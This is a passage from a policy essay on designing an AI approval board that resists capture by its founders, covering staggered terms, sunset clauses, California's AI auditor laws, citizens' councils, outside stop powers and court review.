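The charter sets how many members leave each year but not which ones. After the first year, the six founding members could vote for the three newcomers to leave next, and do the same to their successors each year after that. The founders would then keep their six seats for as long as the legislature renewed the board's powers. To prevent this, the charter has to fix the date each seat becomes vacant.

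Late appointments would help the founders too. If members stay until their successors arrive, the founders only have to delay the appointments. If members leave on time and nobody replaces them, only three founding members remain on the board after two years. A quorum of five would stop those three from acting, but then nobody could approve anything. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and thousands of cases piled up.

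Fixed terms give little protection if a politician can dismiss members early. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, although Hanson's term ran until 2029.

The founders can also try to influence the outside appointments, for example by donating to the politicians who make them or by offering appointees well-paid jobs later. After two years, the founders need the support of only two of the six appointees to have five votes. The table shows how likely the founders are to have a majority if each appointee independently has the same chance of siding with them.

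| Chance that an appointee sides with the founders | Founders have a majority after two years | Founders have a majority after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 47% | 5% |
| 50% | 89% | 50% |

The second round of replacements ends the founders' guaranteed majority, but they could easily keep actual control for another year. If one official chooses all the appointees, the appointees are unlikely to be independent of each other, and the founders need to win over only that official.

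The six founding members could stop the replacements by declaring an emergency. Just before the second round, they could claim, perhaps sincerely, that a foreign laboratory is about to overtake the country, that changing members would be dangerous, and that everyone must stay until the emergency ends. If the board also decides when the emergency ends, they could stay indefinitely.

The charter could let the board stop a dangerous system immediately but bar the board from using an emergency to change seats, terms or the expiry date. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar limit for outside supervisors of AI companies, who could order a short emergency stop but not extend it. Only an independent body could do that.

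### Expiry dates

A sunset clause works only if someone other than the holder of the power decides whether to renew it. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades.

A legislature may renew an expiring power out of habit, and Congress has a mixed record when it makes the decision itself. In 1999 it let the law on independent counsels, who investigated senior officials, expire after both parties came to dislike it. But in 2006 it made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance provisions in the 2001 Patriot Act that were due to expire.

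A sunset clause must also specify what happens if nobody renews the powers. If anyone may then release a frontier model without approval, the race could resume on a date every company knows in advance, and companies might prepare models for it. Legislators who feared that result would have a strong reason to renew the board's powers, however badly it had behaved. If approval is still compulsory but nobody can grant it, releases stop, and the companies themselves will press for renewal.

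A safer clause would end the founders' privileges, keep the safety limits in force, and transfer approvals to an ordinary agency. This would reveal few secrets, since legislators could hear sensitive evidence in private. But it would take time, and the agency would need to hire experts before the changeover.

Approvals can expire too. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every AI agent have a named owner, a stated purpose and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it.

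### Criteria for joining

Published criteria limit the founders' freedom to choose who joins them, as the Antarctic Treaty's research requirement partly does. California is trying a version of this for AI auditors. Ramos reports that on 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that his office describes as the country's first standards for independent AI audits.

According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out an audit covered by the law without registering. Auditors must pay an annual fee, give the state information about themselves and certify that each audit followed the law. They may not audit a company in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state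 can remove an auditor who breaks the rules.

An earlier version of the law also banned auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban during the audit. An auditor could therefore write a lenient report and apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends, unless the general rule on conflicts of interest prevents it.

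The companion law, SB 813, creates a more selective category, independent verification organisations. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate organisations that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods to measure them. The agency must act on their selection and regulation by 1 January 2028, using working groups to collect outside views on standards. The organisations must report to the legislature every year.

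The summary mentions no power to stop a model, so these organisations are closer to inspectors than approvers. An early version of the bill would have let private bodies certify models and later withdraw the certification. If someone sued over an injury, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise. This would have encouraged companies to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

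The quality of the register will depend on standards that the state still has to develop. At a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field had no objective way to judge auditors, according to Citizen Portal. The state may admit incompetent auditors if the standards are vague. If they require years of experience at a frontier laboratory, the register could exclude most people outside the companies, even though it is legally open to them.

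A test of expertise can also favour one opinion. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, wants approvers who understand the potential catastrophic risks of AI, and notes that many machine-learning researchers do not know the field's basic concepts. She also cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how serious they thought the risks were. A board chosen this way would probably be more cautious than AI researchers in general. That may be desirable, but supporters should defend it openly instead of presenting the test as neutral.

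### Choosing members by lot

A random draw makes it hard for founders to influence appointments. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years. After three months of training, they would choose three "constitutions", documents that set the values and rules an AI model should follow. AI companies, research organisations and universities could submit drafts, and so could any member of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. A company would have to train its models on one of the three to qualify for federal contracts.

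If 30% of the public agrees with the founders, a random draw has about a 10% chance of giving their side a majority on a board of nine, but less than a one in 10,000 chance on a council of 100. The founders could still try to persuade members after the draw. Experts from government and industry would write the training materials. A federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would vet the drafts and could recall the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. Each new council would know less than the agency's permanent staff, so the agency could gradually become the real decision-maker.

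Frazier acknowledges that public participation can fail. Facebook once let users vote on some of its policies, but too few took part. Meta, Facebook's parent company, later created the Oversight Board, but the board cannot handle the volume of appeals and has no direct link to users.

Frazier's council could not stop a company from building or releasing a model. Companies could ignore its constitutions if they gave up the federal contracts, and the constitutions would affect how models behave more than how quickly companies build them. The council would therefore neither speed up nor slow the race much. It would also put few secrets at risk, because its members would not need to see model weights or training methods.

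### Separating builders from approvers

A builder that approves its own work has a reason to overlook problems. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX. The American regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. NASA avoids this for its most safety-critical software by using a checking team with separate technical staff, managers and budget.

Separation is harder when the government itself is the builder. Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the US government has brought all AGI development into one project, and proposes that Congress create a board with binding authority over it. The technical teams would need the board's permission at four kinds of checkpoint:

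- before pre-training
- before the further training that follows it
- before the project uses the model internally
- before it gives the model access to more systems, data or computing power

At each checkpoint, the team would have to present evidence that the next step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing members the way the United States chooses the board that oversees safety at its nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. If a supermajority meant four votes out of five, members of one party could not approve a model alone.

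The board would judge only whether a step was technically safe, not how to use the AI against an adversary or whether to open negotiations. This keeps it from becoming a second government, though Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that technical and political judgments are hard to separate, since fear of a foreign rival could make the board accept more risk.

These checks would do more to prevent accidents than to prevent entrenchment. The president would nominate the board and control the project it oversees. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes emergency plans for a coup by insiders but leaves the wider problem of concentrated power for others to solve. She accepts that her rules would delay AGI, because nobody yet knows how to show that much more capable systems are safe. A president who created the project to beat China might not accept that delay.

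### An outside power to stop

An approver who can reject the next model may be unable to stop one that is already training or running. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore give an outside supervisor the power to halt training runs above a set size, the release of models above a set level of capability, and autonomous agents that operate outside a test environment. This power would belong to a named person who does not report to the company's chief executive. All participating companies would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so that no company paid its own supervisor.

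A supervisor may never use the powers it has. The Swiss financial regulator warned Credit Suisse for years and took many lesser measures before the bank collapsed in 2023, but never used its strongest powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore regard a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". A company could halt a real training run once a year while outsiders watch and record how long the halt takes. The supervisor would also have to record its decisions not to act, so that others could review them.

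Companies would also name the person responsible for each important decision. Before anyone acted, a record would state who had supplied the evidence, who had objected and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. If a warning proved right, outsiders could find out who had overruled it. But too much personal blame can make people defensive, as when surgeons refuse very sick patients to protect their success rates. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge decision-makers on the evidence available at the time. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if companies adopt the idea.

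To protect secrets, the public would see only a summary of the record, but the supervisor would see all of it. A company or government could keep the details of a decision secret, but not its existence. Outsiders would still have to trust the supervisor's reading of the evidence.

A company can name its decision-makers without waiting for its rivals, but if it alone let an outside body halt its work, it could fall behind them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a contract that takes effect only after a set number of companies have signed. New York's banks had a similar arrangement before the United States had a central bank. Their clearing house inspected members and could suspend or expel them. Expulsion seriously harmed a bank, but an expelled AI company would still have its models. The contract would therefore need outside support until a law replaced it, for example from cloud providers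 that refused to serve unsupervised companies.

### Protected dissent and exit

Staff often notice a problem before any board does. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any technical employee in the government project halt a training run immediately, much as Toyota workers can stop a production line by pulling a cord. The employee might have to justify the halt within an hour, and a longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people, with the board making the final decision. A hostile employee could use this power to sabotage the project. She considers letting staff only request a halt, but a fast-moving system might then do serious damage before anyone answered.

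For slower disagreements, she points to a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. When an employee raises a technical objection, a panel of three people, preferably from outside the employee's chain of command, examines it, and the employee can appeal. She would also let a representative argue the case so that the employee can stay anonymous. Such a procedure limits entrenchment only if the leaders cannot choose the panel.

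Warnings can travel quickly even under secrecy. In 1959 the US government set up a secure system for urgent intelligence, and within a year it had cut the time a critical report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar system for reports of dangerous AI capabilities. The law would also have to protect the people who send these reports. It now protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk.

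Freedom to leave gives staff more influence over their company's leaders, but it may also create new competitors. A compromise would be to let researchers leave but pay them to wait six months before joining a rival developer or founding one. The leading developers are only about four to seven months ahead of open-weight models, so much of what a researcher knew would be out of date by then.

### Courts and legislatures

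Courts can block emergency actions that have no legal basis, sometimes within weeks. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he returned the mills. A court could also rule that an AI board had no power to postpone the replacement of its members.

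Judges are less useful when the dispute is about secret technical evidence. The US court that authorises surveillance of suspected foreign agents normally hears only from the government. From 1979 to 2012 it rejected 11 of more than 33,900 requests. That rejection rate makes the court look more passive than it was, because the government also changed or withdrew requests after judges raised concerns. Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to raise privacy concerns. A court that reviewed AI approvals could also appoint lawyers to represent companies and members of the public who aren't allowed to see the evidence.

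A legislature can rewrite the charter because it works badly, which a court usually cannot do. To do so, the legislature needs its own information. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests an inspector general with technical expertise and the power to demand records. The Defense Department's inspector general is an existing model. That office reports to Congress twice a year, and its reports become public within 60 days, except for material that would harm national security. Such reviews need not delay approvals, since the inspector can examine the board's decisions afterward.

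### Effects on the race, and on firms and states

Most of these rules would not restart the race, because they change who makes decisions without changing the number of developers. The main exceptions are open entry for developers, an expiry date that also ends the safety limits, and free exit.

| Rule | Could it revive the race? | Can it bind firms? | Can it bind states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published entry criteria | Not for approvers; yes for builders, unless one speed limit covers them all | Yes, by law | Only if a treaty gives qualifying states a right to join |
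| Sunset clause | Yes, if the safety limits expire too | Yes, by law | Partly; the members usually decide on renewal themselves |
| Staggered terms | Unlikely, though vacancies can delay approvals | Yes, by law | For rotating seats, but not for a state that insists on a permanent one |
| Separate builders and approvers | Unlikely | Yes, by law or contract | Yes, if members give an international inspectorate real independence |
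| Outside power to stop | It restrains the race if it covers every builder, but puts a lone signatory at a disadvantage | Yes, by contract at first and then by law | Only while the state consents |
| Protected dissent | Unlikely | Yes, through employment law | Depends on each state's own law |
| Free exit | Yes, if leavers become builders | Yes, with protection for secrets | A state can keep a right to withdraw, but may then race |
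| Review by courts or legislatures | Yes, if they remove the restriction with nothing to replace it | Yes | Yes at home where courts are independent; hardly ever against a great power |

The ten elected members of the UN Security Council show how staggered terms can work among states. They serve two-year terms, and the General Assembly replaces five of them each year. These rules don't apply to the five permanent members.

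Domestic checks also work only where the ruler accepts limits. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes checks and balances for AI but says these depend on a government that can distribute power, as liberal democracies do. A one-party state could copy the nine-member charter word for word and still let the party choose every outside appointee.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang (2026) propose a citizens' assembly as a body that rival states could all believe. It would reflect the diversity of humanity and be independent of governments and AI companies. Landemore and Tang think developers and states would mostly prefer a shared slowdown to a risky lead, but race because they do not trust each other to slow down. To slow down together, developers and states need inspections and a witness whose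 account of the results every side accepts. Evaluators who are engaged by the companies and judge them by the companies' own thresholds could not reassure a rival government.

A trusted witness could help two states slow down together only if each prefers a shared slowdown to racing while the other slows down. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each state, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. Each state should slow down if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do so, and a witness could raise its confidence above that level. But if racing while the other slows down is worth 12, each state does better by racing whatever it believes about the other, so a witness wouldn't help. Trump's refusal to "stifle" AI and Gao Wen's remark that development is "paramount" suggest that both governments may see themselves in the second situation.

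A citizens' assembly would be hard for a few founders to capture, and it would have no AI of its own to entrench itself with. But governments would have to let their citizens take part and speak freely, and an authoritarian state could pressure its participants. Most states would also refuse to show members classified details, so members would have to rely on inspectors' conclusions. The assembly would be better suited to decisions about the general pace of development, which can take months, than to urgent decisions about whether to stop a particular model.
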